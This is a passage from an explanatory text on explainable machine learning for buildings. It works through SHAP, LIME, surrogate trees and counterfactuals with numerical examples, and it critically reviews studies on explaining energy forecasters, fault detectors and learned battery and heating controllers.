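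An operator cannot do much with 480 separate attributions, but they can be combined. Because attributions add up, an engineer can sum the 48 values for temperature to get one total for that sensor, or sum across the sensors to see which hours mattered. The software can also treat each sensor's whole window as a single player. With 10 players there are only 1,024 sets, and each replacement window is a real sequence from the background data, whereas replacing readings one by one can produce a room temperature that jumps from 21 °C to 15 °C and back within two steps. Summing the individual attributions does not generally give the same totals as treating each window as one player.

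Developers also transform inputs before training. They often replace the hour with a sine and a cosine so that 23:00 and midnight are close together, but an attribution for "cosine of hour" means little to an operator. *Explainable AI for Energy Prediction and Anomaly Detection in Smart Energy Buildings* (2023), which used hourly meter data from more than 200 buildings, avoids this by moving such transformations inside the model, so that SHAP works on the readable inputs.

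Noorchenarboo and Grolinger made attributions about 38% less variable by using the 100 training windows most similar to each anomaly as its background data. This also changes what the attributions mean, because they now explain how the prediction for the anomaly differs from predictions for similar windows. If the anomaly is on a hot afternoon and all 100 windows are from hot afternoons, temperature will receive a small attribution, as it did in the cooling example when both cases were at 32 °C.

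The method flags an anomaly when actual consumption is far from the model's forecast, but the attributions explain only the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts 50 kW and the meter shows 90 kW. SHAP can show which inputs led to the forecast of 50 kW, such as a low outdoor temperature and a weekend date. The extra 40 kW has no attribution because the new meter reading is not an input. The explanation can therefore help an operator rule out causes the model already accounts for, but it can't identify what is using the extra power.

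### When inputs are correlated

Kernel SHAP and the interventional form of Tree SHAP compute marginal Shapley values, which means they fill in missing inputs without regard to the ones that are present. Suppose a model uses the hour and the sunlight to predict load, and the software is explaining a prediction for 2 p.m. on a bright day. If the software keeps the sunlight but takes the hour from a background case at 3 a.m., the model has to predict the load for bright sunshine at 3 a.m. The training data contains no such case, so the output depends on how the model extrapolates, and that output still goes into the attribution.

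In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) measured how far this can distort permutation importance, which also breaks the links between inputs. They simulated an outcome from ten inputs with known coefficients, one of which was zero. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests and neural networks. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked them above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. The ranking was still correct for a linear model, since it extrapolates along the same linear relationship used to generate the data. The error therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, a common combination in buildings.

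Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that SHAP has the same weakness. One of their remedies for permutation importance is to predict each input from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, after a transformation that keeps the values within their observed range. The resulting score measures only the information an input does not share with the others. Two temperature sensors mounted side by side may therefore both score close to zero, even if the model relies heavily on the pair.

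The alternative for SHAP is to keep the correlation. Conditional Shapley values fill in the missing inputs from cases that resemble the present one in the inputs that are known. If it is bright outside, the hour comes only from daytime cases. In the small tree, this means using the 80% share of hot cases when there are more than 25 people. The same prediction of 60 kW, against the same average of 26 kW, now has four sets of attributions:

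| Method | People | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP, temperature split first | 6 kW | 28 kW |
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP, people split first | 21.75 kW | 12.25 kW |
| Marginal Shapley values | 9.75 kW | 24.25 kW |
| Conditional Shapley values | 18 kW | 16 kW |

Conditional values also have a drawback, which *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) demonstrates with two inputs that always agree. For example, a room might have two motion sensors that are both on half the time and always together, and a model that copies the first sensor and ignores the second. When both are on, the model outputs 1, which is 0.5 above its average, and the attribution divides that 0.5 between the sensors. Marginal values give all of it to the first sensor. Conditional values give 0.25 to each, because knowing the second sensor's reading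 is enough to predict the output. The second sensor gets half the credit even though a technician could remove it without changing any prediction.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the better definition, because an explanation of a model should not credit inputs that the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and give one example for each definition.

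The researchers support marginal Shapley values with a test on a model that predicts loan defaults. They set each applicant's inputs to the average one at a time, starting with the input that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This is weak evidence because the model was linear on the scale they used. In a linear model, an input's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that input is set to its average, so the other ranking could hardly have done better.

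Their example in favour of conditional values is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes that the model left out but that were closely correlated with the ones it used.

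A developer who wants to know whether an occupancy model would survive the loss of a carbon dioxide sensor needs marginal values, since losing the sensor can break the model only if the model uses it. An engineer looking for every sensor that shows signs of a leaking valve is better served by conditional values. These are harder to obtain because few past cases will match the present one on several continuous readings, so the software has to estimate the conditional distributions with another model, which may be wrong. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes the same trade-off between realistic cases and the amount of computation.

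Even mild correlation between inputs can make attribution rankings less accurate. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated data with 50 inputs and a known linear outcome. They fitted four types of model and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input changes. Over 500 runs, the rankings matched the true order almost perfectly when the inputs were independent. When the median correlation was about 0.2, the rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The true order comes from the process that generated the data, so some of the disagreement may come from the models learning a different function rather than from the explanations.

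Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting attributions for groups of related inputs. In a building, the groups could be weather, occupancy and equipment. Grouping removes the need to divide credit between two sensors that measure nearly the same thing, but it does not help when the groups are correlated, as heat and occupancy are in the small tree.

### What the model uses and what the building does

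Even a perfectly calculated attribution describes the model, not the building. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of a "relevant" input: it may be associated with the outcome, add information that other inputs lack, improve a model's accuracy, change a fitted model's output, or cause the outcome. Marginal Shapley values measure changes in the model's output. Janzing and colleagues describe them as causal in a limited sense, because changing an input value causes the model to make a different prediction, but this doesn't show what would happen if someone made the corresponding change in the building.

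Suppose an office has wall thermostats that a central controller overrides. Tenants still turn them up on cold mornings, so a model trained on the building's records learns that high setpoints go with high heating demand. On one such morning, SHAP attributes 5 kW of the forecast to the setpoint. This correctly describes how the model made its forecast, but an operator couldn't use it to save energy, because turning the thermostat down would lower the forecast without changing how much gas the boiler burns.

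A setpoint's attribution can also be misleading even when the setpoint does control the heating. If people tend to turn up the heating in draughty rooms and the model has no input for draughts, the setpoint's attribution will include some of the heat lost through the windows. Lowering the setpoint by a degree would then save less energy than the attribution suggests.

Acting on an attribution can make matters worse when the model relies on a proxy sensor. A cooling model without a people counter might use carbon dioxide as a proxy for occupancy, and on a hot afternoon, SHAP might rank carbon dioxide as the main reason for a high forecast. An operator could lower the reading by letting in more outdoor air. The model would then predict a lower load, but the real load would rise because the extra air, at 32 °C, would have to be cooled.

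Attributions are closer to causal effects when the data come from a designed experiment. In *Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Energy Performance Assessment in Residential Buildings*, Seraj, Abbaspour and Bahadori-Jahromi (2026) trained boosted trees on more than 8,000 simulated UK homes. They sampled combinations of insulation, heating system, setpoint and other features evenly, so homes with high setpoints were no more likely to be draughty. The model predicted that a flat in Glasgow would use about 189 kWh per square metre a year, compared with an average of about 132. The heating setpoint of 23 °C accounted for more than 26 kWh per square metre of the difference. Within the simulation, it is reasonable to interpret this contribution as an effect of the setpoint.

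The 26 kWh figure compares 23 °C with the mix of setpoints in the dataset and averages over homes with different walls and heating systems, so it is not the amount the residents would save by turning the heating down to 20 °C. An engineer could estimate that saving by rerunning the simulation for their flat at 20 °C. The real flat could still respond differently, because the simulation assumed standard occupancy patterns.

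Some versions of the Shapley value use a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which others, to decide how the missing inputs should respond. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider these versions impractical for most applications because the graph is unknown. Air-handling units are a partial exception, since an engineer knows that the valve position affects the supply air temperature, which affects the room. The part of the graph that shows why somebody turned up the thermostat is much harder to draw.

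## How do surrogate models and counterfactuals explain a prediction?

A surrogate model imitates a black box but is simple enough for a person to read. It can imitate the black box only near one prediction, as LIME does, or as a whole. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction, such as "with 30 people instead of 40, the forecast would have been 50 kW".

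### How LIME works

A black box may be too complicated to imitate everywhere and still behave simply close to one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has four steps:

1. The software makes a large number of altered copies of the case, for example with more people or a lower temperature.
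2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Distant copies get weights close to zero.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using no more than K inputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

Written as an objective, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

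Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, the sum runs over the altered copies z, and π(z) is the weight from step 3. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the linear version it is zero for up to K inputs and infinite for more. Finding the best K inputs exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the model with those inputs alone. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took them less than three seconds on a laptop.

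Kernel SHAP, like LIME, fits a weighted linear model. Sarpong and Commey treat the two methods as the same regression with different weights. LIME's weights do not produce Shapley values, so its coefficients need not add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value.

### Slopes and Shapley values

The cooling formula from the previous section, P = 10 + 0.5N + (T − 22) + 0.05N(T − 22), gives 60 kW for 40 people at 32 °C. A linear surrogate fitted to points very close to this case has coefficients that match the formula's slopes there, which are 1 kW per person and 3 kW per degree.

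The Shapley values for the same prediction were 24 kW for people and 18 kW for temperature, against a reference of 10 people at 24 °C. They differ from the slopes because they cover the whole change from the reference to the present case, while the slopes describe small changes from the present case. An operator deciding whether to admit five more people can use the slope and expect the forecast to rise by 5 kW. To explain why today's forecast is 42 kW above that of a quiet, mild day, the operator needs the Shapley values.

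### How the settings change the answer

The user has to choose the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose the software draws its copies evenly from 0 to 50 people and from 22 to 34 °C. If the neighbourhood is so wide that all the copies count about equally, the coefficients are 0.8 kW per person and 2.25 kW per degree, which are the slopes in the middle of the range. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficients approach 1 kW per person and 3 kW per degree.

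A narrow neighbourhood suits a strongly curved model better, but *Green LIME* (2025) points out that many copies then get almost no weight, so the fit depends on only a few. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 credit records and applied LIME to its predictions for the rest. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. They note that the true local importance of an input is unknown in real applications, so it can't be used to tune the width.

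The explanation also depends on how the copies are sampled. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the standard software for tabular data, which divides each input's values into four ranges that hold equal numbers of training cases. To make each copy, the software picks a range at random for every input, then a value within that range. The surrogate receives only a yes or no for each input, indicating whether the copy is in the same range as the original case, so the software does not report slopes.

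Suppose the ranges are 0–10, 10–20, 20–30 and 30–50 for people, and 22–24, 24–26, 26–30 and 30–34 °C for temperature. If the copies in each range average its midpoint and all copies have equal weight, the explanation for 40 people at 32 °C is that "more than 30 people" adds 18.75 kW and "above 30 °C" adds 13.75 kW, compared with the other ranges. Apart from sampling noise, every case in the same two ranges gets this explanation, including 31 people at 30.5 °C, for which the model predicts only 47 kW. A case just across a boundary can get a very different explanation.

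These ranges can make explanations of tree models misleading. The small tree from the previous section predicts 20 kW at or below 28 °C, and 40 or 60 kW above it, depending on the number of people. For a prediction at 27 °C, LIME uses the range 26–30 °C, which includes hotter copies for which the tree predicts 40 or 60 kW. If all copies have equal weight, LIME's explanation is that being "between 26 and 30 °C" raises the prediction by about 5 kW, even though the tree predicts only 20 kW because the temperature is 27 °C.

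The ranges also limit how narrow the neighbourhood can be. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, that if only the nearest copies count, they all fall in the same ranges as the original, and the surrogate becomes a constant. For linear models, they proved that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes, but that an important input can disappear from the explanation at certain neighbourhood widths.

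LIME usually samples each input independently, which creates the same impossible combinations as marginal SHAP, such as bright sunshine at 3 a.m. Its samples can also fall where the model follows a different rule from the one behind the prediction being explained. When Amoukou and Brunel tested LIME on a model that switches between two formulas, it gave scores to inputs that played no part in the predictions. The same error could occur with a building model that behaves differently in heating and cooling modes.

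The limit K keeps the explanation short but can leave out inputs that affect the forecast. With K = 1 and copies spread over the full range, the surrogate for the cooling formula would keep the number of people and drop the temperature, even though each degree changes the forecast by 3 kW. Because the copies are random, two runs with identical settings can also produce different explanations.

### Fidelity, and LIME on equipment faults

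Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. For classifiers, it can be the share of cases to which both assign the same class. For numerical outputs, a common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f is the black box's output, g is the surrogate's and f̄ is the average of f. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and a surrogate that always outputs the average scores 0. The actual load in the building does not enter the calculation, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity also copies the black box's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating fidelity on the altered copies and showing it to the user, since a linear surrogate cannot be faithful if the black box is strongly curved even close to the case.

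An early study of a heat recycler shows how low local fidelity can be. A heat recycler is the part of an air-handling unit that uses warm air leaving the building to heat the fresh air coming in. Madhikermi, Malhi and Främling (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based Heat Recycler Fault Detection in Air Handling Unit*, collected 26,700 readings from a real unit, including 7,818 from periods with no heat recovery. They trained a neural network and a support vector machine on 70% of the readings, using five air temperatures as inputs. The two classifiers were 97% and 96% accurate on the remaining readings, and the researchers used LIME to explain six random test cases for each.

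The surrogates had an R² of only 0.05 to 0.14 for the five cases that the classifiers labelled normal, compared with 0.27 to 0.57 for the seven labelled as faults. In one of the normal cases, the neural network gave a probability of 1, and LIME's explanation was that waste air at or below 7.1 °C raised the estimate by about 0.34. That explanation had an R² of 0.14, so the surrogate missed most of the variation in the network's output near that case.

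One likely reason is that heat recovery depends on how the temperatures relate to each other. The study gives the recycler's efficiency as

(extracted air − waste air) / (extracted air − fresh air)

With extracted air at 20 °C and waste air at 17 °C, the efficiency is 20% if the fresh air is at 5 °C, but 60% if it is at 15 °C. A surrogate that adds up separate effects for single ranges, such as "waste air above 16.5 °C", cannot represent this dependence well. Madhikermi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that LIME was an adequate tool for building experts' trust, without testing it with any experts. Six random cases also show little about the network's errors. The network missed 255 of the 2,577 faults in the test data, and explanations of those misses would have been more useful to a developer.

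*Explainable AI for Chiller Fault-Detection Systems* (2021) describes another early application, in a Singapore building with six chillers. According to Belikov, Meas and colleagues, in *Explainable AI based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System for Air Handling Units*, the chiller team used LIME to explain a boosted-tree model's output for developing faults, sensor faults and false alarms, and reported that this shortened fault detection time and improved maintenance planning. Explaining false alarms is a good use of LIME because an engineer who sees that an alarm depends on one implausible reading knows which sensor to check. Belikov and colleagues used SHAP for their own classifier. Outside fault detection, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*, mention LIME being used on models of energy performance, indoor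 carbon dioxide and occupancy.

### Surrogates for a whole model

A global surrogate imitates the black box across all its cases. To build one for a load forecaster, a developer runs the forecaster on a year of recorded inputs and trains a small decision tree to predict the forecaster's outputs rather than the metered load. The developer limits the tree's depth so that a person can read it, then measures its fidelity, or how closely it matches the forecaster, on inputs not used to train it. Researchers have built such surrogates for thermal comfort models and have also trained trees to imitate controllers.

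High average fidelity can hide large errors in rare hours. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a forecaster produces only three values over the 8,760 hours of a year:

| Conditions | Hours | Forecaster | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 °C or below | 8,000 | 20 kW | 20 kW |
| Above 28 °C, 25 people or fewer | 720 | 40 kW | 41 kW |
| Above 28 °C, more than 25 people | 40 | 60 kW | 41 kW |

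The surrogate is a tree with a single split, at 28 °C. In the 760 hot hours, it outputs the forecaster's average for those hours, about 41 kW. Over the year it matches the forecaster closely, with an R² of 0.95 and an average error below 0.2 kW, but it is 19 kW too low in the 40 hours of highest demand. Those hours may determine whether the chiller is large enough or how much the site pays for peak demand. The tree also doesn't show that the forecaster uses the number of people.

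R² for the 760 hot hours alone is zero. A second split, on the number of people, would eliminate the error. Real forecasters need many more splits, so the developer has to choose between a tree that is short enough to read and one that covers the rare cases. Giving the peak hours more weight in training makes the tree more likely to use its few splits on them. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this is true only if the surrogate matches the black box everywhere, not just on average.

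### Searching for a counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people affected. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that they would have received it with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns what would have changed the decision without having to understand the model.

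In the cooling example, suppose the operator wants the forecast to be 50 kW instead of 60 kW. At 32 °C the formula reduces to 20 + N, so the number of people would have to fall to 30. With 40 people the formula becomes 30 + 3(T − 22), so the outdoor temperature would have to fall to about 28.7 °C. An operator could make only the first change.

For a black box, software has to search for such changes. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case x′ that minimises

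λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, y′ is the target output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software solves this repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, they add up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each by the input's median absolute deviation, which is its typical distance from its own median. This tends to change only a few inputs.

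The counterfactual that the search returns depends on how it measures distance. Suppose occupancy typically deviates by 10 people and outdoor temperature by 4 °C. Removing 10 people is then a distance of 1, and cooling the outdoor air by 3.3 °C is a distance of about 0.8, so the search returns the change in the weather, which an operator can't make. If the temperature typically deviates by only 2 °C, the same cooling is a distance of about 1.7, and the search returns the change in occupancy. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the outdoor temperature before the search begins, or by asking for several different counterfactuals. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), a chat interface for energy models, generates counterfactuals with a program called DiCE and also lets users test their own changes.

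A counterfactual describes only part of the model's behaviour. The counterfactual with 30 people does not include temperature, even though the forecast depends on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that an input's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that the input is irrelevant.

### Which changes are possible

An unconstrained search for counterfactuals can return impossible values. When Wachter and colleagues explained a model of law students' grades, the search gave values such as −0.3 to a variable that could only be 0 or 1. After they restricted that variable to 0 or 1, one counterfactual contained a grade average of −1.6, and they had to rescale the distance to bring the averages back to normal. For a building, the developer should restrict the number of people to whole numbers and valve positions to between 0% and 100%.

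The values in a counterfactual must also be possible together. If ten people leave a room, its carbon dioxide will fall, so a counterfactual with fewer people and unchanged carbon dioxide describes a state that would not last. *Show Me How* (2025) notes that counterfactual algorithms usually treat inputs as independent, so they could advise an overweight patient to exercise less. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption for one purpose, checking records for errors. If a people counter showed 40 when there were 30 people in the room, correcting the count would not change the other readings.

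*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) calls a counterfactual feasible if it respects the causal relationships between the inputs, and actionable if someone can carry it out. A cooler afternoon is feasible but not actionable. *FACE* (2019) adds that the path to the counterfactual must be realistic. It looks for counterfactuals that are similar to many recorded cases and connected to the present one through other common cases. This would rule out a room that cools by 5 °C in a minute, but it could also rule out a safe setpoint because the building's operators have never tried it.

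Control systems can undo a change as soon as someone makes it. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) address this problem for smart environments that run on written rules. If another active rule would immediately switch a device back, the counterfactual must also disable that rule. Their software discards changes that users cannot control, such as the weather, and ranks the rest by criteria that include how few things would have to change. They tested the explanations on 17 people. A learned controller has no written rules to search, so a counterfactual that closes a cooling valve may not show that the controller would open it again.

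Even a change that lasts may not have the predicted effect. The formula uses the number of people in the whole building, so moving a seminar to another room would not lower the forecast. The operator's most practical option might be to let the rooms get one degree warmer, but this cannot appear in a counterfactual because the indoor setpoint is not an input to the model.

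## How can a learned controller be explained, or replaced by one that can be read?

A learned controller is harder to explain than a forecaster because the reason for an action usually lies in what will happen later. Charging a battery at 2 a.m. raises the electricity bill at first, and makes sense only if power will cost more at breakfast. An explanation based on the 2 a.m. readings can leave that reason out. Developers can try to explain a black-box controller after training or replace it with one that people can read. Both approaches often use decision trees, but a tree that works well as a controller may still be a poor explanation of the black box it came from.

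### How small disagreements compound

Reinforcement learning rewards a controller for the later effects of its actions as well as the immediate ones. Training in a real building would take too much data and time, so developers usually train the controller on simulated data, often covering several years of operation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) explains.

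Model predictive control uses weather and price forecasts to plan several hours of actions. It carries out only the first, then plans again at the next step with new readings.

Suppose a decision tree imitates a battery policy and matches its decisions 95% of the time. With a decision every 15 minutes, the tree will differ from the policy about five times a day. If it fails to charge at 2 a.m., the battery holds less energy at every later step until something makes up the difference. The tree may then reach states that the policy never visited, for which it had no training examples. A surrogate for a weather-driven load forecaster doesn't have this problem, because an error at 2 p.m. doesn't change the inputs at 3 p.m.

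Fidelity, measured as the share of matching decisions, is therefore a poor guide to how well a tree will perform as a controller. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls for measures of "closed-loop" behaviour, in which a controller's actions affect its next inputs. It also proposes using DAgger, a training method that runs the imitator, records what the original policy would have done in each state the imitator reached, and adds those records to the training data.

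### The Karlsruhe battery study

In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained battery controllers for a building with solar panels, used mainly as offices, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They then fitted trees to the controllers' decisions. The data run from 24 June to 25 September 2024, and the researchers kept 20%, about 19 days, for testing.

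The controller receives 21 inputs, including the battery's state of charge, solar output, demand, electricity price, weather, and forecasts of price and demand for the next hour. It sets the battery current between −60 A (discharging) and +60 A (charging). The reward is the cost of electricity under the existing control minus the cost under the learned one, so the existing control scores 0. The learned controller also incurs a penalty whenever the current it sets would overfill or overdrain the battery.

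Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms in the study, advantage actor–critic (A2C) earned the most. To explain its policy, Butt and colleagues grouped its actions into charge, idle and discharge, and fitted a tree with at most five levels of questions. If the battery is more than 90% full, the tree discharges it. Otherwise, the decision depends mainly on the battery's power, the current price, the price forecast for half an hour ahead, and the humidity. They fitted a second tree to the recorded decisions of the existing control, and then scored both trees as controllers:

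| Controller | Total reward (euros) |
|---|---|
| Learned policy (A2C) | 568.49 |
| Tree imitating the learned policy | 29.34 |
| Existing control | 0 |
| Tree imitating the existing control | −1,420.42 |

The first tree keeps only about 5% of the learned policy's gain. Five levels of questions may be too few for a policy with 21 inputs, and errors may have compounded. The loss may also come from limiting the tree to three actions, while the policy can choose any current. Running the policy again with only those three actions would test this last explanation. If it still earned close to 568, the loss would come from the tree's rules. The paper reports neither such a test nor how often the tree and the policy make the same decision.

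The second tree shows that a readable imitation can be misleading. It imitates a control that scores 0, yet it loses more than 1,400. It also contains no idle action. This is probably a flaw in the tree, because Butt and colleagues describe the existing control as idle at night, when demand was low, even though they conclude from the tree that the control never idled during this period. A tree that never leaves the battery idle will keep trying to charge it when it is full or drain it when it is empty, and the penalties for doing so could account for much of the loss.

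An engineer can still learn from the first tree by checking its rule about discharging above 90% against the log, and finding the opposite rule would be a good reason to stop the controller. The tree cannot show how the policy achieves 568, because most of that gain disappears when the tree replaces it. Butt and colleagues accept that the tree can't replace the full policy, which they say is needed for behaviour such as charging in anticipation of demand. They suggest using the tree in place of the existing control because it scores higher and is transparent, but an advantage of 29 euros on one test set is weak support for that.

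A tree also depends on which states the policy encountered. The researchers ran the same A2C policy, without retraining it, on a year of simulated data from another building. The tree they fitted to those decisions was simpler and relied mainly on the state of charge and solar output. An operator comparing the two trees might reasonably think the policy had changed.

### What happens when an input is removed

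Butt and colleagues also removed inputs one at a time, trained new controllers without them and compared the rewards. The table covers the algorithms A2C, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), soft actor–critic (SAC) and deep Q-network (DQN).

| Input removed | A2C | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 568.49 | 222.94 | −131.87 | −20.74 |
| State of charge | −294.26 | −368 | 8.53 | −61.01 |
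| Solar output | 356.62 | 62.38 | −4.15 | −222.31 |
| Demand | 591 | 436 | 151.60 | −50 |
| Price | 31.03 | 310 | −430 | 31.03 |
| Demand forecast | 429.92 | −9,237.12 | −6.89 | −5.27 |
| Price forecast | 332 | 212.28 | −1,573 | −6.89 |
| Humidity | 32.5 | 342.13 | −824.23 | 66.12 |

For A2C, humidity looks as important as price and far more important than solar output. Removing demand raises the reward slightly, to 591. Butt and colleagues say this is because the building has to meet its demand anyway, so only forecasts of demand help the controller plan. They give no specific reason why humidity should matter so much.

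The controller may be using relative humidity as a rough clock, since humidity usually rises overnight and falls in the afternoon, and the inputs include the day, month and year but not the hour. The tree fitted to the A2C policy also uses humidity, which fits this idea. But PPO and DQN both earned more reward without humidity, even though they weren't given the hour either.

Retraining noise could also explain the drop, because each entry comes from a newly trained controller, and training involves random starting values and random exploration. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) reports repeated training runs of SAC on an electricity-grid benchmark where lower scores are better. Four runs scored above 100, while the others averaged 16.2, so two runs with identical inputs could differ sixfold.

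Butt and colleagues give a single figure for each entry in the table, without the number of runs or the spread, so readers cannot tell which differences are real. They also tuned the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, along with other settings to get the best reward. The 568 may therefore partly reflect a lucky seed. If they did not repeat the tuning after removing each input, the comparison favours the full set of inputs.

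Two scores also look odd because they repeat exactly. A2C and DQN both score 31.03 with the price input removed, and two algorithms score −6.89 with different inputs removed. The repeats could be copying errors, or the controllers could have settled into the same simple behaviour, such as hardly using the battery.

Until someone repeats the runs with several seeds, the rise of 22.5 after removing demand is too small to interpret, and the drop after removing humidity is only a reason to investigate. Even with many runs, the method would show only whether a retrained controller can manage without an input. An auditor might want to know whether the original policy relies on that input, and it may do so heavily even if a retrained controller could compensate for the loss.

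### SHAP on the policy and on the building model

Butt and colleagues rejected SHAP for their controllers because they consider its attributions unstable in reinforcement learning. They argue that a policy depends on sequences of states and actions rather than on independent contributions from each input. They don't report testing this.

A trained policy is a function that turns the current inputs into an action, so SHAP can divide the difference between that action and an average one among the inputs. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for an industrial compressed-air system and charts the attributions for single decisions and averaged over many. Neither these attributions nor the Karlsruhe tree shows why an action will help later, because both only link current inputs to a current action.

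With predictive control, engineers can instead apply SHAP to the model of the building, which makes ordinary predictions, such as the next room temperature. The objection about sequences of actions is therefore weaker. Henkel, Kasperski and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Interpretable Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of Building Energy Systems using SHAP*, after finding only three earlier papers that used post-hoc methods for building control.

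They used a simulated house in Brussels from BOPTEST, a public test system for building controllers. The 192-square-metre house has a heat pump that supplies underfloor heating. One neural network predicted the change in room temperature and another predicted electricity use, and an optimiser used both predictions to set the heat pump's power. They trained two versions of each network on simulated data from early January. In the data for the first version, BOPTEST's standard controller ran the heating, so the room temperature varied little. In the data for the second, the setpoint changed at random within the comfort limits.

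SHAP showed that running the heat pump harder raised the predicted temperature in the network trained on random setpoints, as it should, but lowered it in the network trained on standard control. The electricity network trained on standard control also relied heavily on room temperature. Henkel and colleagues suspect that it was reproducing the behavior of the old controller, which lowers the setpoint when nobody is home, so that cool rooms and low electricity use coincide in the data.

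Despite these flaws, both versions cut costs compared with the standard controller in a two-week test in January, with a small increase in discomfort. The version trained on random setpoints did better, and in a test in April and May it was the only one that saved money. SHAP could reveal that the other network had the wrong sign for the heat pump, but not how much this error would cost or in which season.

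The researchers already knew from earlier work that networks trained on standard control generalised poorly, so SHAP helped them explain a known problem. Its use in choosing inputs is stronger evidence that SHAP is useful. SHAP gave low values to the four inputs that encoded the time of day and week. When the researchers retrained the networks without them, control performance changed little in January and improved in spring.

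The background data may have contributed to the wrong sign. Henkel and colleagues used the random-setpoint data as the background for every network, so the networks trained on standard control had to make predictions for conditions that were rare in their training data. This test is relevant because an optimiser also tries unfamiliar actions, but background data from standard control might have given different attributions.

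SHAP values for the building model do not explain the controller's choice, which also depends on prices, comfort limits and the optimiser's search. If the heat pump starts at 4 a.m., an operator would learn more from the predicted temperatures and costs with and without the early start.

### Checking and repairing a tree

A decision tree that replaces a black-box controller needs to control the building well, but it doesn't have to make the same decisions as the black box. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) starts from a predictive controller that uses a learned building model to try out 1,000 random sequences of setpoints. Because the sequences are random, the controller can choose different setpoints in identical conditions. At one point in a simulated day, it had a more than 10% chance of choosing 22 °C, the highest heating setpoint it used, and a similar chance of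 choosing 15 °C, the lowest.

An and colleagues turned this controller into a tree as follows:

1. They took states from the building's past data and added small random changes, so that the tree would also learn about similar conditions.
2. They ran the random search many times for each state and kept the setpoint it chose most often.
3. They fitted a decision tree to the resulting pairs of states and setpoints.
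4. They checked the tree's leaves, the end points that hold its decisions, and repaired any that failed.

The check works because each leaf covers a definite range of inputs, which software can find by following the questions that lead to that leaf. The setpoint must be above the room temperature if the leaf covers rooms that are too cold, and below it if the leaf covers rooms that are too warm. For example, a leaf that sets the heating to 17 °C for rooms between 18 and 19 °C would fail. The software replaces a failing setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, about 22 °C in winter.

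For rooms already within the comfort range, the right setpoint depends on the weather and on how many people are present. Here An and colleagues only estimate the probability that the room will still be comfortable at the next step, 15 minutes later. They tested the trees in a simulated five-zone building in January, using weather data for two cities:

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | 599 | 1,646 |
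| Leaves repaired | 0 | 88 |
| Probability of staying comfortable at the next step | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Energy saved by the tree, compared with default rules | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Energy saved by the best earlier learned controller | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

An and colleagues report that the tree saved 68.4% more energy than the earlier controller and improved comfort by 14.8%. The energy figure is close to the average of the increases in savings for two cities, 15% in Pittsburgh and 121% in Tucson, where the earlier controller had saved little. For both cities combined, the tree saved about 37% more energy.

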